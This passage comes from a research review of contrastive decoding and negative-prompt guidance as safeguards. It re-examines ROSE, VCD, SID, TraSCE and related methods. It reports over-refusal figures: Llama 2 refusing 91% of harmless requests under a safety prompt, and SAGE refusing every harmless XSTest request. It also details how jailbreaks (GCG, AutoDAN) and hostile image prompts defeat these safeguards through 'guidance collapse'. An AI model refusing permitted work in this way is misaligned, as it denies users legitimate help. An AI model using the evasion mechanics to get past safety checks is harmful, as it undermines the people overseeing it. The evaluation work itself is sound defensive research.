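General ability did not seem to suffer. On the exam questions in MMLU, accuracy rose by 0.2 points for Alpaca-7B and 0.1 for Vicuna-7B. On AlpacaEval, where ChatGPT compares answers to everyday requests, Alpaca's win rate rose from 37% to 43% and Vicuna's from 48% to 53%. But Zhong and colleagues published XSTest results only for the 200 unsafe requests, not for the 250 harmless ones designed to detect over-refusal.

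A test of how much the reverse prompt's wording matters compared four negative conditions on Alpaca-7B. The first was an empty prompt. The second replaced the safety prompt's words with nonsense, casting the model as a "pineapple-scented juggler". The third swapped key words for their opposites, and the fourth was the hand-written prompt used in the main tests. CValues and SafetyBench are multiple-choice tests of safe and responsible judgement.

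| Negative condition | CValues | SafetyBench, Chinese | SafetyBench, English |
|---|---|---|---|
| No contrast | 68.8 | 56.4 | 60.2 |
| Empty prompt | 71.4 | 53.6 | 55.1 |
| Random words | 71.7 | 56.4 | 59.6 |
| Opposite words | 72.1 | 57.0 | 60.2 |
| Hand-written | 72.5 | 57.6 | 60.7 |

On CValues, the nonsense prompt produced 2.9 points of the 3.7-point gain. It doesn't describe unsafe behaviour, so the improvement must come mainly from amplifying the safety prompt, which a contrast with almost any other prompt would do. The hand-written description added 0.8 points, which could be chance on 1,712 questions. On SafetyBench, the nonsense prompt didn't help and the empty one made results worse, so the description mattered there, but the full method gained only 1.2 points in Chinese and 0.5 in English.

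These results all come from multiple-choice tests. Zhong and colleagues did not repeat the comparison on written answers, where ROSE gained most. On DangerousQA, Alpaca-7B scored 24.0 under the reverse prompt and 25.0 with no system prompt, so an empty negative condition might have worked nearly as well on that test.

Other evidence suggests that the description of the behaviour contributes to the gains. Reverse prompts that lowered the CValues score more when used alone tended to give larger gains when used as negative conditions. This is only a correlation, but the guidance formula predicts it.

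### A general push toward "yes"

Researchers have examined the contrast most closely in models that answer questions about images. These models often hallucinate, describing objects that are not in the picture. Visual Contrastive Decoding (VCD) uses the same picture with added noise as its negative condition, and Self-Introspective Decoding (SID) keeps only the parts of the picture that get the least attention from the model. Instruction Contrastive Decoding (ICD) leaves the picture unchanged and adds a misleading instruction to the prompt. In theory, each negative condition provokes hallucinations, and the subtraction removes them.

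Yin, Si and Wang (2025), in *The Mirage of Performance Gains*, re-tested these methods on POPE, a benchmark of questions such as "Is there a chair in the image?" Half the correct answers are "yes". They began with greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely token. The table gives results for the model LLaVA-v1.5-7B on two sets of questions.

| Questions and measure | Greedy decoding | VCD | SID |
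|---|---|---|---|
| COCO random, accuracy | 87.1% | 88.6% | 87.9% |
| COCO random, "yes" answers | 39.2% | 46.4% | 42.3% |
| GQA adversarial, accuracy | 80.9% | 78.0% | 79.9% |
| GQA adversarial, "yes" answers | 54.0% | 63.3% | 57.8% |

Both methods produced more "yes" answers on both sets. This raised accuracy where the model had answered "yes" too rarely and lowered it where the model already answered "yes" too often. The negative conditions had not provoked hallucinations. With a degraded picture, the model missed objects and usually answered "no", so subtracting its prediction favoured "yes".

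If the gain comes from a general shift toward answering "yes", simpler ways of causing that shift should also work. Yin and colleagues tested two separately: adding "Answer Yes if possible" to the question, and changing the answer to "yes" whenever the probabilities of "yes" and "no" were close. Neither method gives the model any new information about the picture.

| Accuracy on COCO random | LLaVA-v1.5-7B | LLaVA-v1.5-13B | Qwen-VL-7B |
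|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 87.1% | 86.7% | 85.9% |
| VCD | 88.6% | 89.2% | 87.7% |
| SID | 87.9% | 87.2% | 86.5% |
| Request to answer "yes" | 87.6% | 90.2% | 87.3% |
| "Yes" in close cases | 89.6% | 90.0% | 88.2% |

The plausibility threshold is another source of gains when the software samples tokens at random. In one example, the model gave the correct answer, "no", a probability of 91.2% and "yes" 8.8%, so ordinary sampling would answer wrongly about one time in eleven. The usual threshold of 0.1 removes "yes" because it is less than a tenth as likely as "no", so the model always answers correctly.

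Yin and colleagues therefore sampled with the threshold but without the contrast, using three models and three sets of GQA questions. The threshold alone raised accuracy by an average of 1.4 points across the nine combinations, compared with 0.9 for ICD, 1.2 for SID and 2.0 for VCD. They conclude that the threshold accounts for nearly all the gains. That holds for ICD and SID, but the threshold does not explain about 0.6 points of VCD's gain.

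### Captions without the contrast

A general push can easily look like an improvement on yes/no questions. *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs* (Bendre, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) extended the test to free-form captions for 500 photographs. The table gives the percentage of captions that mention at least one absent object. VCD and SID both include the usual threshold of 0.1.

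| Method | LLaVA-v1.5-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | InternVL3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 57.4 | 31.2 | 33.5 |
| VCD | 57.2 | 28.8 | 33.5 |
| SID | 51.8 | 29.6 | 33.2 |
| Threshold alone | 53.4 | 23.5 | 29.7 |
| Greedy decoding | 50.0 | 22.8 | 29.4 |

Adding the contrast to the threshold made the captions worse in five of the six comparisons. The exception was SID on LLaVA, and even there greedy decoding did better.

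Bendre and colleagues attribute the threshold's benefit to making sampling resemble greedy decoding. In longer text, however, the resemblance is limited at the usual threshold of 0.1. They measured the overlap between the vocabulary of sampled and greedy answers, where 1 means identical. For LLaVA, a threshold of 0.1 raised the overlap from 0.34 to 0.41, while the highest possible threshold raised it to 0.97. The lower threshold probably helps by removing unlikely tokens that lead to errors in the caption.

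Bendre and colleagues also replaced the contrast with random noise of similar average size and kept the threshold. On LLaVA, 57.2% of captions made with VCD mentioned an absent object, compared with 51.4% for the noise matched to VCD. For SID the figure was 51.8%, compared with 51.5% for its matched noise. The researchers conclude that the contrast carries no signal about hallucination. VCD's contrast looks worse than uninformative, because an adjustment unrelated to the picture should have done about as well as the noise.

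A further test used 9,000 POPE questions to see whether the contrast distinguishes hallucinated "yes" answers from correct ones. VCD pushed 96.5% of the hallucinated answers further toward "yes". Ranking answers by the size of the push separated the two groups with an accuracy of 0.52 for VCD, 0.64 for ICD and 0.69 for SID, where 0.5 is chance. A simple classifier applied to the model's internal activations scored 0.96 at detecting whether the object was present, so the activations contained the information but the subtraction mostly didn't use it.

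Adding one fixed number to the "yes" score on every question raised accuracy from 85.5% to 86.9%. SID reached 85.9%, and VCD and ICD both fell to 85.0%. Bendre and colleagues chose the fixed number using the same questions, which gives it a slight advantage. But even applying VCD's average shift equally to every question gave 86.5%, so varying the shift from question to question lowered VCD's accuracy.

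### Errors that contrast can correct

The result for audio models is less negative. In *How Contrastive Decoding Enhances Large Audio Language Models*, Lin, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared contrastive methods with greedy decoding on multiple-choice questions about recordings. The threshold can't explain any gain over greedy decoding, because the most likely token always passes it.

The best method for Qwen2.5-Omni used the question without its recording as the negative condition, at w = 1. It raised the model's average accuracy on SAKURA, which tests recognition of animals, emotions, gender and languages, from 69.6% to 82.7%. The same method raised DeSTA2.5-Audio's accuracy on SAKURA only from 75.0% to 76.1%, and lowered its accuracy on MMAU, a harder test, from 62.1% to 59.2%.

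Lin and colleagues sorted each model's original errors by type and measured how often contrast corrected each type, averaging over two methods that remove or distort the audio. For Qwen2.5-Omni, contrast corrected 41% of false claims that there was no recording and 34% of guesses or refusals, but only 23% of wrong answers backed by specific reasons and 19% of wrong answers given without reasons. The first two types made up two-thirds of Qwen2.5-Omni's errors but few of the other models' errors, which explains much of the difference in gains.

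Without the recording, Qwen2.5-Omni tends to begin its answer with "Hmm" or "Sorry". Subtracting the prediction it makes without the recording therefore makes hesitant openings less likely. Among answers that falsely claimed the audio was missing, 56% became correct when the first word changed, compared with 11% when it did not. For errors with specific reasons, changing the first word made almost no difference.

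Contrast also turned some correct answers into wrong ones: 5.6% of Qwen2.5-Omni's, 8.9% of DeSTA2.5-Audio's and 6.2% of those from the third model, Audio Flamingo 3. When a model is already accurate, even a low rate of these new errors can outnumber the corrections. Contrast corrected about 17.6% of Audio Flamingo 3's errors, so at these average rates it would lower the model's accuracy if the model answered more than 74% of questions correctly without contrast.

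All three studies find that the negative condition pushes the model in a general direction, and that the benefit depends on whether the model's errors lie in the opposite direction. In the image models, a fixed shift or greedy decoding did at least as well as contrast, but in Qwen2.5-Omni, contrast produced large gains that greedy decoding did not. However, Lin and colleagues did not test a fixed penalty on "Hmm" and "Sorry", which might have produced some of the same improvement.

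### From hallucination to described behaviour

Most of these negative conditions are damaged inputs, whereas a safety operator would describe the behaviour to avoid. The closest equivalents to such a description performed poorly. ICD's misleading instruction left the picture intact, so the model could recognise objects about equally well under both conditions, and the subtraction cancelled most of the information about them. Lin and colleagues also tried a negative instruction such as "Ignore Audio", applied only when the model was uncertain. Across the nine combinations of three models and three benchmarks, average accuracy rose in two, stayed the same in one and fell in six.

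Avoiding hallucination also requires facts that a general push cannot supply. Steering away from abuse or dangerous advice may not require such facts, because a model that is too willing to comply could benefit from a general push toward refusal. Failures on POPE are therefore weak evidence that contrast can't change a model's conduct, though they are stronger evidence about how to test it. A model could score well on some POPE questions by answering "yes" indiscriminately, much as it could score well on a benchmark of only harmful requests by refusing everything.

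The threshold problem applies only to some safety studies. ROSE and PREADD did not use a threshold, so it cannot explain their gains.

### ROSE against an ordinary safety prompt

In *A Systematic Study of Training-Free Methods for Trustworthy Large Language Models*, Si, Li and colleagues (2026) re-tested ROSE on four models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They also tested Llama 2's safety prompt alone. ROSE uses that prompt as its positive condition, so comparing the two isolates the effect of the contrast. Each cell gives the results with no method, with the safety prompt and with ROSE, in that order.

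| Measure | Mistral 7B | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused, % | 67.5, 90.0, 82.5 | 98.5, 100, 99.0 | 90.5, 97.5, 83.0 | 88.0, 97.5, 70.0 |
| Truthfulness, % | 48.7, 50.4, 56.1 | 31.5, 32.3, 34.8 | 30.7, 36.1, 44.8 | 41.1, 43.3, 53.1 |
| Accuracy on bias questions, % | 86.7, 76.8, 67.7 | 46.1, 42.1, 42.2 | 83.7, 73.9, 68.6 | 94.8, 92.4, 86.7 |
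| MMLU, % | 55.6, 52.1, 52.4 | 23.7, 22.0, 22.3 | 45.4, 28.4, 28.5 | 63.8, 55.7, 48.8 |
| Answer quality out of 10 | 8.18, 7.84, 7.16 | 6.96, 5.88, 6.68 | 7.50, 7.85, 7.81 | 8.95, 8.94, 8.29 |

Every model refused more harmful requests with the safety prompt alone than with ROSE. Both Llama 3.1 models refused fewer harmful requests with ROSE than with no safety method. The 70B model refused 97.5% of harmful requests with the prompt alone and 70% with ROSE. With 200 requests, that gap is too large to be due to chance.

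Si and colleagues suggest that Llama 3 rarely gives unsafe responses even under a reverse prompt. That would explain a lack of improvement but not a decline. For refusals to fall, the reverse prompt must make them more likely than the safety prompt does, perhaps because a well-trained model is especially likely to refuse a blatant request to ignore the law. If the model would begin with a refusal 95% of the time under the safety prompt and 99% under the reverse prompt, guidance at w = 1 would lower the refusal rate to about 78%.

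The way Si and colleagues counted refusals makes the size of the decline uncertain. They searched responses for phrases such as "I cannot" and words such as "illegal" and "harmful", so an answer that complies but includes a warning can count as a refusal, and a refusal in unusual words can count as compliance. Results for SAGE, a prompting method that asks for a safety judgement before each answer, show how misleading such counts can be. With SAGE, Mistral was counted as refusing every harmless request in XSTest, yet its answers on another test were rated higher in quality than without it.

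ROSE most clearly improved truthfulness, measured with multiple-choice questions about common misconceptions. It beat the safety prompt by 2.5 to 9.8 points on all four models and scored highest of the methods tested. Its reverse prompt tells the model to share false information, so that description may have contributed to the gain, but nobody tested a random prompt for comparison.

Accuracy on questions designed to expose social bias fell on every model. The safety prompt caused part of that loss, and on three models the contrast added to it. On MMLU, the prompt caused nearly all of the loss on Llama 3.1 8B, but on the 70B model the contrast lowered the score by another 6.9 points. Zhong and colleagues saw no loss on MMLU, but they compared ROSE only with a baseline that already had the safety prompt.

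On Mistral, over-refusal was 9% without any method, 23% with the safety prompt and 12% with ROSE. Compared with the safety prompt, the contrast reduced refusals of both harmful and harmless requests. This looks more like a general push toward answering than better recognition of harm. On Llama 2, the safety prompt raised over-refusal much more, from 40% to 91%.

Si and colleagues also tested attacks that were written in advance and not adapted to the defence. GCG adds a string of characters chosen to prevent refusal, and AutoDAN adds readable text for the same purpose. The figures are the percentages of attacks that did not produce a refusal.

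| Model and attack | No method | Safety prompt | ROSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, GCG | 78.0 | 10.0 | 18.0 |
| Mistral 7B, AutoDAN | 76.0 | 61.0 | 25.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, GCG | 58.0 | 5.5 | 14.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, AutoDAN | 71.0 | 52.5 | 21.5 |

The contrast helped against AutoDAN but left both models more exposed to GCG than the prompt alone did. These results rely on the same phrase matching, so they don't measure whether an answer was harmful.

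Activation steering was no more dependable. Adding a refusal vector raised Mistral's refusals from 67.5% to 75% but cut its answer quality from 8.18 to 5.59, and it slightly lowered refusals on both Llama 3.1 models. A vector intended to improve truthfulness raised refusals on all four models but cut Mistral's answer quality to 1.74. Si and colleagues mostly reused settings from earlier studies, so better tuning might reduce the damage.

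ROSE was also the slowest method. On Llama 2, an average response took 19.3 seconds with ROSE, 8.5 seconds with the safety prompt and 8.6 with neither. With ROSE, memory use during generation peaked 6.5% above its starting level, compared with 2.6% for the unmodified model.

Si and colleagues write in their introduction that methods that change output predictions bring modest gains in safety and truthfulness and usually have little effect on usefulness or robustness. This description fits DoLa, which contrasts predictions from different layers of one model and changed most scores very little, but not ROSE, which produced both large gains and large losses.

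### Controls for a convincing test

Researchers can test whether the description in a negative prompt causes a gain by adding the method's parts one at a time and measuring the effect of each.

| Version of the model | What any further gain would show |
|---|---|
| Plain safety prompt | Ordinary instructions help |
| The same prompt with the threshold | Removing unlikely tokens helps |
| Prompt, threshold and matched noise | Any disturbance of this size helps |
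| Prompt, threshold and a random negative prompt | Amplifying the safety prompt helps |
| Prompt, threshold and the real negative prompt | The description of bad behaviour helps |

The plain prompt should be written as carefully as the one used with guidance. It should also tell the model to avoid the behaviour the negative condition describes, because otherwise the guided model receives more information. Guidance roughly doubles the computation, so a fair baseline could use the extra computation to have the model check its own draft.

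The threshold control matters only when the software samples, since the threshold alone changes nothing under greedy decoding. For the noise control, the software must draw a separate number for each token, because a number shared by all tokens would cancel in the softmax. Noise that matches only the mean and spread of the real contrast values could also miss rare, extreme contrasts like the one that favoured "NetMessage". Shuffling the real values among the tokens that pass the threshold would preserve those extremes.

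A re-test needs several random negative prompts of the same length and format as the real one, because a single nonsense prompt can have effects of its own. Using several would show how much the results vary. None of the five studies ran this whole series. Zhong and colleagues came closest for a described behaviour, but they tested it only on multiple-choice questions.

The test questions need controls as well. Yin and colleagues recommend reporting how many correct answers a method makes wrong, which Lin and colleagues did. The equivalent for safety is to include harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. Comparing guidance with a fixed bonus for refusing, set to produce the same overall refusal rate, would then show whether guidance separates the two kinds of request any better.

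An operator can first run the model under the negative prompt alone. If the unwanted behaviour is no more common than under the positive prompt, the contrast has nothing useful to subtract. Zhong and colleagues published this measurement for Alpaca, whose safety scores fell sharply under the negative prompt. Si and colleagues did not publish it for the Llama 3.1 models, so why ROSE made those models refuse less often is unconfirmed.

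## Tests with prompts meant to defeat the suppression

Most of the tests so far used ordinary prompts, or prompts that unintentionally lead to unwanted output. A safeguard also has to work against users who want the content it suppresses. These users try many prompts and keep whichever one works, so a persistent user can still have a good chance of success when the average failure rate is low. If each attempt had an independent 2% chance of getting through, a user who made fifty attempts would have a 64% chance of succeeding at least once.

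The studies below assume an attacker who can submit any prompt but can't alter the software. An attacker who controlled the decoding could reverse the sign of the contrast, which would amplify the described behaviour. Pei and colleagues reverse it on purpose to steer toward a sentiment.

Researchers usually test a defence by running published collections of hostile prompts, such as Ring-A-Bell, P4D, UnLearnDiffAtk and MMA-Diffusion, and using a classifier to check the images for nudity or violence. The attack success rate is the share of images the classifier flags.

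### When the two predictions coincide

Jain, Shibuya and colleagues identified a specific way for negative prompts to fail in *Rethinking Negative Prompting for Concept Suppression*, which they first posted in 2024 and have since revised. Starting from the negative prediction, the guidance formula gives

guided prediction − ε_neg = (1 + w) × (ε_pos − ε_neg)

The guided prediction's distance from the negative one is therefore (1 + w) times the gap between the two predictions. If a hostile prompt makes the model predict nearly the same noise as the negative prompt does, the gap shrinks toward zero and the guided prediction approaches the negative one. Jain and colleagues call this guidance collapse, and it can happen even when the two prompts share no words.

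Suppose one number measures the unwanted content in a prediction, with 0 for the empty prompt and 1 for the negative prompt. At w = 6.5, the software multiplies the gap by 7.5. The last column shows the same calculation starting from the empty prompt's prediction, which is the first of the two repairs described below.

| User's prompt | Its prediction | Guided, negative anchor | Guided, empty anchor |
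|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 0 | −6.5 | −7.5 |
| Close to the negative prompt | 0.9 | 0.25 | −0.75 |
| Same as the negative prompt | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| More explicit than the negative prompt | 1.1 | 1.75 | 0.75 |

In the third row, changing w makes no difference. In the fourth, the contrast points toward the unwanted content, and raising w to 19 would increase the figure from 1.75 to 3. This may be why stronger guidance made attacks more successful when Jain and colleagues tested it on Stable Diffusion 1.4. Raising w from 6.5 to 19 increased the average attack success rate on three sets of Ring-A-Bell prompts from 27% to 50%. Image quality also fell.

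Even a collapsed negative prompt offers some protection, because it keeps the unwanted content at 1 in this example. Without a negative prompt, the software would contrast the hostile prompt with the empty prompt and amplify that content to 7.5. This may partly explain why an ordinary negative prompt cut attack success on Ring-A-Bell from 89% to 27%.

Jain and colleagues measured the gap at every denoising step to check whether hostile prompts shrink it. The gap was below 1.0 in 39% of measurements for hostile prompts and 10% for benign ones, and the average gap was smaller for hostile prompts throughout denoising. This supports their explanation, but an openly sexual prompt would probably also have a small gap, and they did not compare the gaps in successful and failed attacks. Most measurements for hostile prompts were above 1.0, so many attacks may work without the gap nearly disappearing.

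### Two repairs

Their method, TraSCE, first changes the anchor:

ε_empty + (1 + w) × (ε_pos − ε_neg)

If the gap closes, the model now falls back on what it would generate without a prompt.

The second repair nudges the noisy image itself, at each step, in the direction that makes the gap smaller. This seems backwards, but with the new anchor, a closed gap means that the hostile prompt no longer has any influence. To spare ordinary requests, the software scales the nudge by

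exp(−gap² / 2σ²)

With σ = 1, the setting used for nudity, this factor is 0.88 for a gap of 0.5, 0.14 for a gap of 2 and 0.01 for a gap of 3, so the nudge is negligible unless the two predictions are already close.

On Ring-A-Bell, the new anchor alone lowered average attack success from 27% to 9%, and adding the nudge lowered it to 2%. With the old anchor, the nudge lowered attack success from 27% to 12%. Collapse alone can't explain that result, because closing the gap with the old anchor should leave the model with the unwanted prediction. The last row of the example suggests that when the hostile prompt is more explicit than the negative prompt, closing the gap removes the excess that guidance would otherwise multiply.

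Jain and colleagues compared TraSCE with Safe Latent Diffusion, an early attempt (2023) to turn negative prompting into a safety system. Koulischer and colleagues describe Safe Latent Diffusion as pushing away from an unsafe description only where the predictions for that description and the user's prompt overlap. The first four columns of figures give attack success rates, with Ring-A-Bell averaged over its three sets of nudity prompts. The FID column is for images generated from everyday captions.

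| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Ring-A-Bell | P4D | MMA-Diffusion | Violence | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No suppression | 89% | 99% | 96% | 99.6% | 16.7 |
| Safe Latent Diffusion, medium | 91% | 68% | 66% | 97% | 21.2 |
| Safe Latent Diffusion, maximum | 33% | 36% | 52% | 40% | 28.8 |
| Ordinary negative prompt | 27% | 24% | 44% | 95% | 18.3 |
| TraSCE | 2% | 4% | 17% | 50% | 17.4 |

An ordinary negative prompt suppressed nudity better than the strongest setting of Safe Latent Diffusion and degraded the images less, but it did almost nothing against violence. TraSCE still let through half of the violent images, though the classifier for violence is less reliable than the one for nudity. TraSCE cut attack success on Ring-A-Bell from 82% to 7% on FLUX.1-dev, a newer generator.

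A test with ten kinds of object showed more collateral suppression than the FID figures did. The researchers named one object in the negative prompt and asked for each of the other nine. Without suppression, a classifier recognised the requested object in 78% of images. This fell to 57% with an ordinary negative prompt and 56% with TraSCE, so most of the loss comes from negative prompting itself. With two methods that edit the model's weights using a list of content to preserve, the rate was about 79%.

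TraSCE is also slow, taking 14.3 seconds per image compared with 5.5 for an ordinary negative prompt and 6.8 for the new anchor without the nudge.

### Whether the empty prompt is a safe fallback

A model may produce nudity even when the prompt is empty or harmless. *Fake it till you make it* (2022) reports that an early version of Stable Diffusion, with its safety filter off, sometimes generated nudity for "sarong" and for "ski mask" with certain backgrounds. These were only two of the 100 categories inspected.

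The prediction for an empty prompt also depends on the partly formed image. If the first few steps have already begun a nude figure, the model may finish it. Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, observed something similar in models whose developers had edited the weights to remove an object or an artist's style. They ran the original model for 5 of 50 steps and let an edited model complete the image. With one editing method, a classifier recognised the supposedly erased concept in 43% of the results, compared with 4% when the researchers asked for it by name. When the original model ran for 10 steps, the rate was 62%. Contrastive guidance leaves the weights untouched, so the model keeps its full ability to finish such an image.

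Jain and colleagues do not report how often the empty prompt alone produces unsafe images. For nudity, the low success rate of attacks on TraSCE suggests that the fallback is usually safe, at least when it takes over early enough. For violence, the 50% success rate could mean that the model often failed to reach the fallback or that the fallback was itself violent. An operator could test the fallback by generating a few thousand images from an empty prompt and running the same classifier on them.

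### Estimating whether the concept is present

Concept Removal Guidance, which Choi and colleagues published in June 2026, does not rely on the gap between the user's prompt and the negative prompt for its push. At each step it compares two squared distances:

|ε_pos − ε_empty|² − |ε_pos − ε_neg|²

The score is positive when the prediction for the user's prompt is closer to the negative prediction than to the empty one. On the scale of the earlier example, a harmless prompt scores −1 and a prompt that matches the negative prompt scores 1. The method combines the scores from earlier steps with a score for the model's current estimate of the finished image.

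If the total is below a threshold, the software leaves the prediction alone. Otherwise it subtracts the smallest multiple of ε_neg − ε_empty that would bring the total down to the threshold. This direction doesn't depend on the user's prompt, so the software can still use it when ε_pos and ε_neg are equal. With a threshold of 0 and no earlier steps to count, the smallest change in the example would lower the matching prompt's prediction from 1 to 0.5. Choi and colleagues found that a larger correction was more robust and multiplied the change by 1.8, which would lower the prediction to 0.1.

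In theory, Dynamic Negative Guidance also corrects for collapse, because it weights the push by q / (1 − q), where q is the estimated probability of the unwanted concept. When the true probability is 0.99, the gap has shrunk to 1% of the difference between the safe and unsafe predictions, and a weight of 99 restores almost all of that difference. But if the software estimates q as 0.98, the weight is 49 and restores only about half. Overestimating q can make the push far too strong.

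Choi and colleagues give this sensitivity as one reason the method is unstable. They add that "not nudity" covers countless kinds of picture, which makes q hard to estimate from a text prompt. In their tests, q often stayed too low to trigger a useful push. Making the method react more strongly caused saturated or blurred images. They tried to prevent this by capping its strength more tightly, but that raised attack success on MMA-Diffusion from 14% to 39%. They had replaced one of the method's approximations with their own, so these results do not describe the original version exactly.

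The next table gives their attack success rates for nudity. FID here compares each method's images for everyday captions with the unmodified model's, so it measures how much the method changes harmless pictures. It is not comparable with the FID in the previous table.

| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Ring-A-Bell | P4D | UnLearnDiffAtk | MMA-Diffusion | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No suppression | 92% | 85% | 66% | 95% | – |
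| Safe Latent Diffusion, maximum | 76% | 79% | 51% | 89% | 62.6 |
| Negative prompt, fixed strength | 20% | 34% | 18% | 45% | 51.7 |
| Dynamic Negative Guidance | 21% | 23% | 18% | 14% | 56.0 |
| TraSCE | 18% | 29% | 13% | 49% | 57.1 |
| Concept Removal Guidance | 2% | 3% | 6% | 16% | 36.1 |

TraSCE did far worse here than in its inventors' tests, where attacks succeeded 2% of the time on Ring-A-Bell and 4% on P4D. The sampler may explain part of the difference. When Choi and colleagues switched to a deterministic sampler, the attack success rate against TraSCE fell from 29% to 14% on P4D, though it rose to 55% on MMA-Diffusion. But they flagged an image only when the classifier was at least 60% confident, compared with 45% in most of the original tests, which should have lowered the measured success rates.

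TraSCE's small lead over the fixed-strength negative prompt is less surprising, because that baseline may already have contained much of TraSCE's first repair. In this study, the fixed-strength method subtracts a multiple of ε_neg − ε_empty from the positive prediction. If the software also applies ordinary guidance to the user's prompt with the same multiplier, the result is the same formula that TraSCE gets with its new anchor.

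Concept Removal Guidance had an advantage in the tests on P4D and MMA-Diffusion because Choi and colleagues built its negative prompt from the words that scored highest on images made with prompts from those same collections. When they used eight words suggested by the chatbot Grok instead, attack success rose from 3% to 5% on P4D and from 16% to 27% on MMA-Diffusion. The method still beat TraSCE and the fixed-strength negative prompt with the same words, but Dynamic Negative Guidance did better on MMA-Diffusion, at 23%.

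The trade-off between safety and fidelity also remains. Lowering the threshold from 45 to 0 cut attack success on MMA-Diffusion from 21% to 8% but raised FID from 31 to 52, about the same FID as with the fixed-strength negative prompt. The safeguard covers only the content described in its negative prompt. With a negative prompt for nudity, 89% of attacks aimed at violence still succeeded, compared with 28% with a negative prompt for violence.

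*Decoupled Safety Control* (October 2026) attributes such failures to using a single unsafe description to define what to avoid, detect whether it is present, correct the image and decide when to stop. This works poorly when an image contains both harmful and acceptable content. The proposed method chooses a strong correction, a milder one or no extra correction based on the current state of the image. Adding it to Safe Latent Diffusion lowered attack success on MMA-Diffusion from 88% to 17%. Image quality improved slightly but was still worse than without any safeguard (an FID of 32.7, compared with 25.0).

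All of these tests used prompts written earlier against other targets, such as the ready-made attacks used on ROSE, and none adapted them to the new defences. Someone who can study a defence can use the same prompts and also look for better ones, so the published success rates are closer to a minimum than to an estimate of what a determined attacker could achieve. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that adaptive attacks may get past their method and recommend it only as one layer of protection.

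### Whether text guidance can collapse

TraSCE tests only image generators, so whether the same collapse occurs in language models can only be inferred. The formula allows it, because the ratio p_pos / p_neg has no effect at any strength if each token has the same probability under both prompts.

Chat models may be especially vulnerable because both conditions usually contain the user's request and differ only in the system prompt. A hostile request that overrides the system prompt could make the model favour the same unsafe opening under both conditions. Disguised off-topic requests may have got past the single-purpose agents for a similar reason.

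However, text guidance depends on the ratio of two probabilities, which can be large even when the difference between them is small. Suppose a refusal has a probability of 5% under a safety prompt and 2% under a reverse prompt, and the only alternative is an unsafe answer. Guidance raises the probability of refusal to 12% at w = 1 and 47% at w = 3. The usual plausibility threshold would discard the refusal and prevent even this increase.

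*SafeDecoding* (2024) found that language models under several attacks still gave refusals some probability, but gave unsafe answers more. Guidance could therefore amplify the refusals, provided that their probability differed between the two system prompts. *SafeDecoding* did not test whether it would.

The formula has the same weakness in text diffusion models, which revise many words at once. *The Tokens Strike Back* (Yusuf, Shin and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that estimates an unsafe prediction from 500 to 1,000 examples of unsafe text and pushes the model's own prediction away from it. In theory, the push grows as the text becomes more likely to be unsafe, which would offset the shrinking gap. Computing the correct strength would require processing nearly all of the safe training data at every step, so the software uses an approximation with a setting chosen by hand. Yusuf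 and colleagues note that the theoretical safety guarantee then no longer applies.

Collapse may also become more likely as an answer gets longer and both prompts share more text. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) provides the closest measurement, comparing a safety-trained version of Llama 3.1 8B with its base model on harmful requests. A form of contrastive decoding kept the two models' predictions further apart at every position than ordinary decoding did, though the difference still shrank as the answer went on. This evidence is indirect, because two separately trained models may diverge more than one model under two prompts.

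TraSCE's repair would be hard to transfer to chat models. In an image generator, a small gap between the two predictions is a useful warning because a harmless prompt usually leads to a prediction unlike the one for nudity. In a chat model, a safety prompt and a reverse prompt may both produce "Paris" when the user asks for the capital of France. The predictions can also agree because the model refuses under both prompts, which Qi and colleagues use as the sign of a malicious request. Agreement could therefore mean a harmless answer, a reliable refusal or a successful attack, and an operator could not tell which from the size of the gap alone.
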